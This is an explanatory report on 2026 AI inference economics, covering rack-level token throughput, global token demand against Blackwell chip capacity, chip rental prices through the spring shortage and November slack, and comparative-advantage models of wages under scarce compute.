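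If the rack did one stage after the other, the memory would be mostly idle during reading and the arithmetic circuits would be mostly idle during writing. Operators avoid this with "chunked prefill": while the chips write one batch of answers, they also work through pieces of the next batch of prompts. A full cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two column totals:

**cycle time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds**

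Each cycle produces 1,000 tokens for each of the B users. Dividing 1,000 × B by the cycle time gives the rack's output:

| Users at once | Cycle time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 940 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 330 |

Up to about 870 users, each extra user adds a lot to total output because each reading of the weights serves everyone. Beyond that, the arithmetic circuits are fully busy, and extra users only make everyone's answers slower.

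Speculative decoding also reduces the time spent writing. A small "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves one reading of the large model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple writing speed for a batch of a given size and raise total output by 1.6 to 2 times. It doesn't help once arithmetic is the limit.

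Real racks fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI found that real systems reach 65% of peak arithmetic speed, which lowers the maximum from 667,000 tokens per second to 433,000. The full model, which also includes a delay of 5 milliseconds per step, gives about 400,000. This estimate is an extrapolation, because Epoch AI's largest test runs were much smaller than a full rack at full load. Before calibration, the model overestimated the speed of the test runs fivefold on average, although the error was smaller for the runs with the highest output.

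### From one rack to the world

Companies had bought about 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 racks of GB300s. A GB300 rack can do 1.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as a GB200 rack, so it should generate about 600,000 tokens per second.

- 27,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10.8 billion
- 21,000 × 600,000 ≈ 12.6 billion
- Total ≈ 23 billion tokens per second

Epoch AI estimates the total at 20 billion. It also considered requests with 25,000 tokens of input, which are typical of coding agents, and requests with 128,000, which occur in long coding sessions. The table converts all three results into numbers of workers, using Epoch AI's thinking-speed rate of 240,000 tokens per working day and the 0.8 to 8 million tokens implied by METR's software tasks.

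| Input : output tokens | Output per second | Output per day | Workers at thinking speed | Workers at the METR rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 : 1,000 | 20 billion | 1,700 trillion | 7.2 billion | 220 million–2.2 billion |
| 25,000 : 1,000 | 6 billion | 520 trillion | 2.2 billion | 65–650 million |
| 128,000 : 1,000 | 500 million | 43 trillion | 180 million | 5–54 million |

Context length alone changes the answer 40-fold. The top row suits short chats better than a day's work, and the thinking-speed rate assumes that each AI token is worth as much as a token of human thought. The most realistic figures are therefore the METR-based ones in the lower two rows, which range from 5 million to 650 million workers. The estimate of 100 million from scaling up OpenAI's workforce falls inside that range.

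The model leaves out the 60% of the world's compute that isn't in these chips, but it assumes that the other 40% is all installed and used for inference. These simplifications partly offset each other. If half of all chips did inference, the total would probably be of the same order of magnitude.

Most customers also want a better model than Kimi K2.6. It scored 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That was 8 points below GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in April 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), although Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's price is close to cost. If both guesses are right, GPT-5.5 takes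 almost four times as much hardware to serve, so the chips could generate only about a quarter as many of its tokens.

### Caching and the limit on memory

The long-context figure of 500 million is probably too low for real agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the chips read all 128,000 tokens from scratch. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test based on recorded coding sessions, the earlier steps are already cached, so the chips process only the new tokens.

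If the whole prompt is already in the cache, memory bandwidth limits how many tokens the rack can serve. At 128,000 tokens, each user's cache takes up about 4.2 gigabytes, and the rack has to read all of it for each token it writes for that user.

- 576 terabytes per second × 30% of peak ≈ 173 terabytes per second
- 173 terabytes ÷ 4.2 gigabytes ≈ 41,000 tokens per second for each rack
- 41,000 × 48,000 racks ≈ 2 billion tokens per second

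That is four times the original figure, and it raises the METR-based count to between 22 and 220 million workers. The calculation leaves out the time for reading the weights and any new input, but also the gain from speculative decoding.

Long sessions can also be limited by memory capacity. *Heterogeneous Computing* points out that a system whose memory is full can leave most of its arithmetic speed and bandwidth unused. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for the model and about 3,000 caches of 4.2 gigabytes each. At Epoch AI's minimum acceptable speed of 35 tokens per second, the rack has enough bandwidth to write for only about 1,200 users at once. But agents' caches still take up memory while the agents wait, for example for a program to run its tests. If agents waited more than about 60% of the time, the rack would run out of memory before it ran out of bandwidth. SemiAnalysis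 notes that operators have to move part of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, which are slower, and bring it back when the agent resumes.

### How many tokens people use

No one publishes figures for the world's demand for tokens, so Epoch AI used several proxies. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products, including search summaries. Exponential View, a research and newsletter business, estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second.

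Both figures very likely include input tokens, while the capacity figures count only output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, Google's 1.2 billion tokens include about 130 million output tokens. This matters because processing an input token takes far less chip time than generating an output token, and agents handle far more input than output.

Epoch AI compares Exponential View's 5 billion directly with its capacity figures. It concludes that the chips could serve the whole world at short and medium contexts, where they can write 20 billion and 6 billion tokens. By that comparison, they would fall short tenfold at long contexts. But the conclusion changes if both sides count only output:

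| Input : output tokens | World use, output per second | Capacity, output per second | Capacity ÷ use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 : 1,000 | 560 million | 20 billion | 36 |
| 25,000 : 1,000 | 190 million | 6 billion | 31 |
| 128,000 : 1,000 | 39 million | 500 million | 13 |

On a model like Kimi K2.6, the chips had ample capacity at every context length. Much of the 40-fold drop in capacity comes from counting only output tokens. With input tokens included, capacity falls less than threefold, from 180 billion tokens per second at the shortest context to 65 billion at the longest.

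### If every programmer used AI like Apple's or Meta's

Current use may understate future demand, because most people use AI lightly. Epoch AI therefore looked at software engineers, who use it most.

Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, if each output token comes with 25 tokens of input and most of the input is cached. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At the same ratio, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.

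The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 47% of developers used AI every day. That makes about 14 million daily users:

- At Meta's rate: 14 million × 1 million a day ≈ 160 million tokens per second
- At Apple's limit, with Opus 4.7: 14 million × 5 million a day ≈ 810 million per second
- At Apple's limit, with Kimi K2.6: 14 million × 25 million a day ≈ 4 billion per second

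The highest figure would take up two thirds of the 6 billion tokens per second that the Blackwell chips could generate at this context length. But Apple's $300 a day is a limit, and engineers may spend much less. If 14 million engineers each spent that much on 250 working days a year, the total would be about $1 trillion, or $75,000 per engineer, which is more than many of them earn. Meta's rate is also an uncertain guide, because many of its 85,000 employees aren't programmers.

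Epoch AI adds that the chips would have difficulty meeting demand if all these engineers worked with 128,000 tokens of context. A fixed budget makes that less of a problem, because longer prompts leave less money for output. At that length, $300 buys only about 7 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, which lowers the highest estimate of demand from 4 billion to 1.1 billion tokens per second. That is about twice the 500 million the chips could generate without caching, but within the 2 billion they might generate with it.

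### How fast demand and capacity grow

Google's token count and Exponential View's world total both grew about tenfold in a year. The chips' workload probably grew less, since some of the new tokens came from small models or from agents rereading cached text. Price changes also affected the totals, so these figures don't show how demand would grow at a fixed price.

Epoch AI found in May that the chips' total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits token output, so Epoch AI projected that the number of tokens the chips could generate with a fixed model and context length would grow 3.4-fold a year. Growth was nearly the same for short and long requests.

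Li's index, published in November, gives a higher growth figure for agents, 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute, so the average unit of 8-bit compute could run almost 80% more agent work than a year before. The 4.6-fold growth is still less than half the tenfold growth in token use.

Revenue suggests demand grew more slowly than that. The leading developers' revenue recently grew fivefold a year, according to Li and Bye. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the average price buyers paid per token fell by 17% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. If both figures apply to the same customers, their token purchases grew about sixfold a year (5 ÷ 0.83). This is a rough check, since much of the revenue comes from subscriptions rather than sales per token.

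Demand from some groups is rising much faster. According to Epoch AI, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. A year at that pace would multiply it by about 4,000, so the trend can't last long. But it suggests that even heavy users can still find uses for much more AI when their employer pays.

### The falling price of a given performance

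The same chips can also do more work if a smaller model becomes good enough for it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less.

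Prices fell fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score. Two years later, they were falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall would come from lower profits, which don't free up any chips.

Better hardware explains only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year since 2023 (more than the 30% used above to project chip spending). Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall by 1.49 leaves an almost ninefold yearly fall due to smaller models, better software, lower profits and other causes.

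The price of ordinary work has probably fallen less. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared posted prices across the whole market and found that the price per token, adjusted for model quality, fell by about 52% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling over the shorter period for which Zhu had data on tokens per task, because reasoning models used more tokens. The results differ from Roodman and Bye's partly because Zhu averaged over all kinds of models, while Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could reach each score.

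*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also reports that the price per token fell by about 70% a year at a fixed level of capability and speed, while the average price paid fell by only 17%. The difference suggests that buyers used most of the savings to get better models.

### Why efficiency can increase the demand for chips

Suppose a better model halves the chip time needed to review a legal contract. If law firms review the same number of contracts, they need half as many chips. But at half the price, they might also start checking every routine invoice and email. If they run three times as many reviews, they need 1.5 times as many chips as before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

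So far, new demand seems to have outweighed the savings. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI, while the price of a given level of performance fell 13-fold. Some of that spending went to research and training, so it doesn't measure customer demand alone.

The savings are also mostly on older tasks. A task that a model first managed two years ago may now need very little chip time, but one that only the newest models can do still needs a large model and a long chain of reasoning. If customers keep moving to the hardest work, they can use up the chips however little chip time older tasks need.

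### When demand would overtake capacity

The time until demand catches up depends on how much spare capacity there is now and on the difference between the two growth rates:

**years = log(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log(demand growth ÷ capacity growth)**

The table applies this to three starting points at 25,000 tokens of context, counting from early 2026.

| Starting point | Capacity ÷ demand | Demand 10×, capacity 3.4× a year | Demand 10×, capacity 4.6× | Demand 6×, capacity 4.6× |
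|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers spend Apple's limit on Kimi K2.6 | 1.5 | 5 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| World use, on a model as costly as GPT-5.5 | 8 | 2 years | 2.7 years | 8 years |
| World use, on Kimi K2.6 | 31 | 3.2 years | 4.4 years | 13 years |

The answers run from five months to thirteen years, too wide a range to predict when a shortage will start. Epoch AI judged in May that a compute crunch was near or had already begun, which fits the first row best. The other rows probably overestimate the time, because they assume that all Blackwell chips serve customers around the clock. Labs keep many chips for research, and demand has peaks. If people used a whole day's tokens within eight hours, the chips would need three times the average capacity, which would cut a margin of 8 to less than 3. A single developer can also run out of chips while others have spare capacity.

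Demand for tokens would overtake supply sooner if models grew larger, contexts grew longer, or heavy use spread from programmers to other office workers. Better caching and small models good enough for most work would delay it. If demand did overtake supply, Epoch AI expected the largest models to rise in price and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

Demand might also fail to keep up with the chips about to ship. Li and Bye calculate that if companies used 20% of the compute produced from 2025 through 2027 to serve paying customers, they could sell $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion of output a year at current prices. With fivefold yearly growth, the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. To use that capacity, customers would have to spend several times more than the trend implies, or prices would have to fall so far that the same money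 bought several times as many tokens.

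## What shortage looked like in 2026, and the slack that followed

AI companies don't publish how many requests they turn away, so the best evidence of a compute shortage is what they pay for chips and what they withhold from customers. Renting an Nvidia B200 cost $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and nearly $10 by early November. Rents fell over the next few weeks, and some AI companies tried to find others to take over chips they had rented but didn't need.

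Ornn, a company that tracks chip rentals, recorded these prices:

| Date in 2026 | One hour on a B200 |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| Late April | $4.95 |
| 30 May | $6.11 |
| 8 November | about $9.95 |
| 24 November | $9.07 |

The first two prices come from Tunguz, and the third comes from *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (TechNews 科技新報, 2026). The November prices come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a news report on a Chinese investors' site.

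### How companies rent chips

Besides large cloud companies such as Amazon, AI developers rent chips from "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave that do little else. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market by the length of the deal:

- Up to three months, including "on-demand" chips rented by the hour
- Three months to about three years, mostly for startups and smaller labs
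- Four or five years, mostly for the leading labs, which often take 50 megawatts or more at once (about 24,000 GB300 chips)

Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, chips become unavailable before the price goes up. One-year contract prices react faster because startups and leading labs that have run short compete for those chips.

### The spring shortage

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Sources in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) put the rise at 20% to 30%. Many people in the industry had expected older chips like the H100 to get cheaper in 2026 as Nvidia's more efficient Blackwell generation arrived.

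SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has an interest in an active market. But cloud companies also raised their prices. Amazon raised the list price of a server with eight H200s by 15%, according to *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* (2026), a vendor's blog post. Tunguz reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20%.

Much of the new demand came from coding agents. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter, largely because of its agent, Claude Code. Supply tightened at the same time. Some types of memory cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed new clusters.

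By March almost no AI chips were left to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none. Customers with on-demand chips held on to them, and some sublet part of their clusters. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Staff at the largest companies described the same problem. On 25 February Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). Even at 1% a day, the gap would be 38 times as large after a year, so growth that fast can't have lasted long. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute".

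### Who loses under each kind of rationing

Lennart Heim, a compute researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that AI companies with too few chips preferred to limit usage so that everyone could still get some. The alternative was to raise prices until enough customers left.

In late March some of the heaviest users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic said that users would reach these limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from running on flat-rate subscriptions. Limits are hard to avoid with a flat fee, because a subscriber who uses ten times as much AI costs the company about ten times as much but pays the same. Usage caps affect heavy users most, especially those who can't move their work to quieter hours, and someone who asks three questions a day may never notice them.

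When a company makes a smaller model the default or lowers a default setting, experienced users can change it, but casual users may get worse answers without knowing why. Heim said that Anthropic had started to make Claude Sonnet, a cheaper and less capable model, the default. Claude Code's developers also lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

Poor service does the most damage to businesses that have built a product on the model. *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (Ji, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic's core services had been available about 99.1% of the time. That amounts to almost 80 hours of downtime a year, compared with five minutes under the industry's "gold standard". Some of those outages may have had causes other than a lack of chips.

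Higher rents hurt companies whose contracts are about to expire. A startup that signed a three-year deal in 2025 keeps its old price, while a competitor that needs the same chips in April 2026 may pay twice as much. CoreWeave also extended its minimum contract from one year to three, which may exclude young companies that can afford the hourly rent but can't commit to three years of it. Some smaller labs agreed to pay more than 20% in advance.

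When a company drops a product, even users who would have paid more for it lose it. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding agent Codex each week grew to four million. Scientific American treats the closure as a sign of the shortage, though OpenAI may have had other reasons too. Anthropic initially offered its newest model to only about 40 organisations, which Tunguz attributes to both limited capacity and security.

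Anthropic restored some of the lost service as it found more chips. In May it rented the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI. Anthropic planned to use the chips to improve service for its Pro and Max subscribers, according to 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center*.

### Why rents kept rising until autumn

The B200's price slipped in June, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would return to its May peak of $6.11. By November the price was more than 60% above that peak.

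Renting chips became more expensive while AI services became cheaper. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Both can happen if each chip produces more tokens, or if Anthropic makes less profit per token.

Customers could afford these rents because AI work was still cheap compared with human work. In an earlier section, Li and Bye's forecast implied that each H100e can do the work of 1 to 5 full-time employees. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100e:

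- $9.07 × 168 hours ≈ $1,520 a week
- 2.5 × 1 to 5 employees ≈ 2.5 to 12.5 employees
- $1,520 ÷ 2.5 to 12.5 ÷ 40 hours ≈ $3 to $15 per hour of work

At the March price, the same work cost about $0.80 to $4 an hour. This assumes the chip is busy all week with tasks the model can do, and leaves out the model developer's profit. Even a fourfold rise in rent left the hardware cheaper than an office worker in a rich country.

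### The turn in November

Investors became nervous before rents fell. *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, lost about half their value in the month to 6 November.

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs that prices were falling more broadly. SpaceX had cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per chip-hour to $10–12, roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for leases starting in early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the market price.

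SpaceX had reason to act early because many of its leases are short. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company with five-year contracts would have had fewer chips to lease out again.

Over the next ten days, more signs of slack appeared:

- The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, rents on some multi-year contracts had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks.
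- Eugene Cheah, the chief executive of Featherless AI, said the company had leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average rent.
- Brokers said that startups were reselling rented capacity. One well-known startup was doing so even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month, according to Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*.
- In early December SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10% in November. For many contracts it was the first monthly fall on record.

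The 10% and 30% to 40% figures don't necessarily conflict. SemiAnalysis measured how the general price of two chips changed over a month, while The Information's figure covers only some contracts, possibly those with the largest discounts.

A new US rule freed up compute for other customers by barring Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Owners began to look for new tenants for about 300 megawatts of capacity, enough for some 144,000 GB300s, or 360,000 H100e, about 1% of the world's running compute. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack in China rose to $2.8 million.

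### Temporary surplus, overcommitment or the end of scarcity

SemiAnalysis did not think demand had weakened. For most of 2026, the leading labs and large cloud companies took nearly all new capacity on five-year contracts. Prices in the few shorter deals were distorted, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). In November buyers could bargain again because several suppliers had capacity for 2027. Nvidia and its partners were preparing more than 600 megawatts, SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts, and the 300 megawatts that Chinese companies could no longer use were also available.

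These projects total 3.9 gigawatts, or about 4.7 million H100e if they all use GB300s. That is 16% of the 30 million H100e running in September. If all these chips came on top of normal capacity growth of 3.4- to 4.6-fold a year, and demand kept growing six- to tenfold, demand would absorb them in seven weeks to seven months. SpaceX will probably keep some of its chips, so the surplus may be smaller.

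Some prices had already recovered. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 and prices for the H100 and H200 also rose, while the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that only deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in high rents, but SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s for its own model, Grok, and would accept only chips that were already running.

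Some of the slack probably also came from smaller firms that had committed to more compute than they needed. In spring, companies that feared a shortage signed long contracts and kept chips they weren't fully using, which made the shortage worse. A startup still has to pay for its servers when it pauses between training runs, so it tries to sublet them, and chips that added to a shortage in March can then add to a surplus in November.

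Tight credit made this harder for smaller firms. 财联社 lists higher financing costs and delays in building data centres among the reasons for weaker demand for Nvidia's chips. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, cites Anthropic's expansion to argue that money probably won't be the immediate limit for the leading labs. Tight credit may also have raised some rents. H100s cost almost 60% more to rent in late November than a year earlier, and analysts in 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) suggested that this reflected tighter lending, perhaps because companies that can't borrow to buy new chips have to rent old ones.

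The evidence that the shortage really ended is weak. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, said that if the reports were true, rents had only just begun to fall. But on 24 November, renting a B200 still cost almost four times as much as in early March, when renters were already struggling to find chips. Even the discounted H200 price of $5 an hour was more than twice the March price of about $2. If chips were plentiful, competition should push rents down towards the cost of providing them, which is roughly $2.40 to $3.60 an hour for a GB300 by the estimate below.

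### Will two labs outbid everyone?

SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argued in August that OpenAI and Anthropic would take most new chips because they earn more from each one. He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026).

A megawatt of computing costs a lab about $10 million to $15 million a year, by Patel's estimate, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one, so it can outbid a company that earns only $20 million. The lab spends the profit on training better models, which earn more per chip, and then it can bid again. The two labs took about a third of the compute that came online in 2026. 许's Chinese summary of the interview, *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, says Patel expected them to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt and to take 70% to 80% of new compute by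 2028.

A megawatt powers about 480 GB300s, which together provide 4.2 million chip-hours a year. Dividing by that number turns Patel's figures into hourly rents:

| | Per megawatt, per year | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cost of compute | $10–15 million | $2.40–3.60 |
| What the labs would pay | $25–50 million | $6–12 |
| Anthropic's highest revenue | $50 million | $12 |
| SpaceX's small clusters, before the cut | $63–65 million | $15–15.50 |
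| SpaceX's small clusters, after the cut | $42–50 million | $10–12 |

Before the cut, small customers paid more per chip than the large labs did, and more than Anthropic's highest revenue would have covered. The labs still got about a third of the new compute, partly because they could sign five-year contracts for whole data centres, and cloud companies can borrow cheaply against such contracts. High earnings help a lab make these commitments, but the lab doesn't need to offer the highest hourly rent.

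The $50 million also applies only to chips that serve customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If its megawatts were divided the same way, revenue averaged less than $17 million per megawatt used, not far above the basic cost. Anthropic can justify paying $25 million or more only if additional chips would serve customers it now turns away, or if research with them pays off later.

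Anthropic decided to return 50,000 H200s, possibly just to replace old hardware. Patel says the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $800 billion for Google's and other companies' chips. Without that explanation, the return would seem to contradict the argument that every extra chip earns several times its rent, since Anthropic would have kept the chips if that were true. Musk's claim that large clusters are still getting more expensive also fits Patel's view, since the leading labs want those most.

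Smaller labs are still in the market. Reflection, an AI startup, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300s starting in July (Saleem, 2026, *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs*). By early December, a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027.

Even if Patel's forecast for 2028 is right, other users could still get more chips than they do now. Their share of new compute would fall from about two thirds in 2026 to between 20% and 30% in 2028. But if the amount added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, it will be 6.25 times as large in 2028 as in 2026, and they would get about two to three times as much new compute.

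## The economics of allocating scarce compute

Even if AI were better than people at every task, people might still have work, because a chip doing one job can't do another at the same time. The opportunity cost of using a chip for a job is what it would have earned in its best other use. The popular version of this argument is economics blogger Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), a repost of a 2024 essay.

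### A doctor, an engineer and too few chips

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI produces five times as much value in medicine as the human, but using it there means giving up $2,000 of engineering work to gain $1,000. Its owner therefore uses it for engineering, and the human works as the doctor. The AI has a comparative advantage in engineering and the human has one in medicine.

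Smith doesn't calculate the doctor's wage, but a few more assumptions are enough to find it. Suppose one server can handle five appointments an hour, a human doctor can handle one, and each appointment is worth $200 to the patient. Engineering can use 100 servers and medicine another 50. Any servers left over can sort photographs, earning $100 an hour each. Competition sets every server's rent at the value of the least valuable job that still gets a server.

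| Servers | What they do | Rent per hour | Cost of an AI appointment | Most a human doctor can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Engineering | $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| 120 | Engineering, some medicine | $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| 200 | Engineering, medicine, photographs | $100 | $20 | $20 |

Comparative advantage exists in every row and explains who does which work, but pay depends on how scarce the servers are. The doctor's wage falls by 90% once there are enough servers for both jobs.

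Smith says his argument holds only if something limits AI without limiting people. Compute meets this condition because people don't need chips to think. They do need energy and land, so a shortage of either would limit them too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but their numbers collapsed because they took up city land and human care that had become more valuable elsewhere. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land, though he thinks these may prove unnecessary. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that the main bottlenecks are specific to chips.

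### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who has also sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. In the model, people and computers can both do any kind of work:

**work done = human work + compute used ÷ α**

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work, such as an hour of bookkeeping. Each kind of work has its own α, which is infinite if no computer can do the work. The economy has a total amount of compute, Q, to divide among all kinds of work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that Q keeps growing without limit.

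Work is a "bottleneck" if continued economic growth requires either more of it or a limitless rise in its price. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is "supplementary": the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays reasonable. This may include hospitality, crafts, customer support and, according to Restrepo, academic economics.

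AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose computers did all the research and people grew all the food. As chips multiplied, research would expand but the food supply would not. Food would become so valuable that owners would move compute into farming. People might keep farming, but alongside AI. Restrepo's conference slides compare a world where only people do the bottleneck work to one with plenty of bread and no wine. Restrepo counts the energy for running machines as part of Q.

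### Why a wage equals the compute a worker saves

Suppose one unit of output takes an hour of research and an hour of bookkeeping. AI needs 10 units of compute to do the research and 2 to do the bookkeeping, so 12 units of compute produce one unit of output without any people.

A person who does an hour of research frees 10 units of compute, which can produce 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83 units of output elsewhere. An hour of bookkeeping frees only enough compute to produce 0.17 units. Someone who can do both should therefore do research, and will earn 0.83 units an hour. Employers won't pay more than that because they could use AI instead, and they can't pay less because a competitor would hire the worker away.

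**wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to do the same work**

Adding compute doesn't change this wage. It only adds output, and the income from that output goes to the owners of the compute. With ten people doing an hour of research each:

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 108 | 8.3 | 7.7% |
| 12,000 | 1,008 | 8.3 | 0.8% |
| 120,000 | 10,008 | 8.3 | 0.08% |

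Labour's share of income tends to zero even though nobody's wage falls. Supplementary work doesn't prevent this. If a waiter's wage rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace the waiter, restaurants would switch to AI. Such jobs can last, but their pay can't grow as fast as the economy.

Prices from November 2026 give a rough wage ceiling. A B200 rented for about $9 an hour, and at 15% utilisation it delivers 7.5×10^14 FLOP/s. An hour of computing at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, therefore cost about $12. If software could do any desk job with that much computation, no desk job could pay much more than $12 an hour at those rents. The ceiling would be $1,200 at 10^17 FLOP/s and 12 cents at 10^13. But every employer would want the software, and the world's chips could run only about 19 million such workers, so rents and the ceiling would both rise until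 more chips arrived.

### How much computing all human brains do

The Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the computing power of all human brains combined at roughly 10^18 FLOP/s, an error that makes the model's long run seem closer. In Restrepo's paper, 10^18 is the top of the range for a single brain. The paper gives that range as 10^16 to 10^18 on one page and 10^15 to 10^18 on another, where it multiplies the range by a population in the billions. For 8.1 billion people, the wider range gives a total of about 8×10^24 to 8×10^27 FLOP/s.

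Fortune's figure implies about 10^8 FLOP/s per person. By that estimate, a single H100 could match 16 million people, and the chips running in September 2026 would have had 60,000 times humanity's computing power. If each brain instead performs 10^15 FLOP/s, those chips had less than 1% of humanity's computing power.

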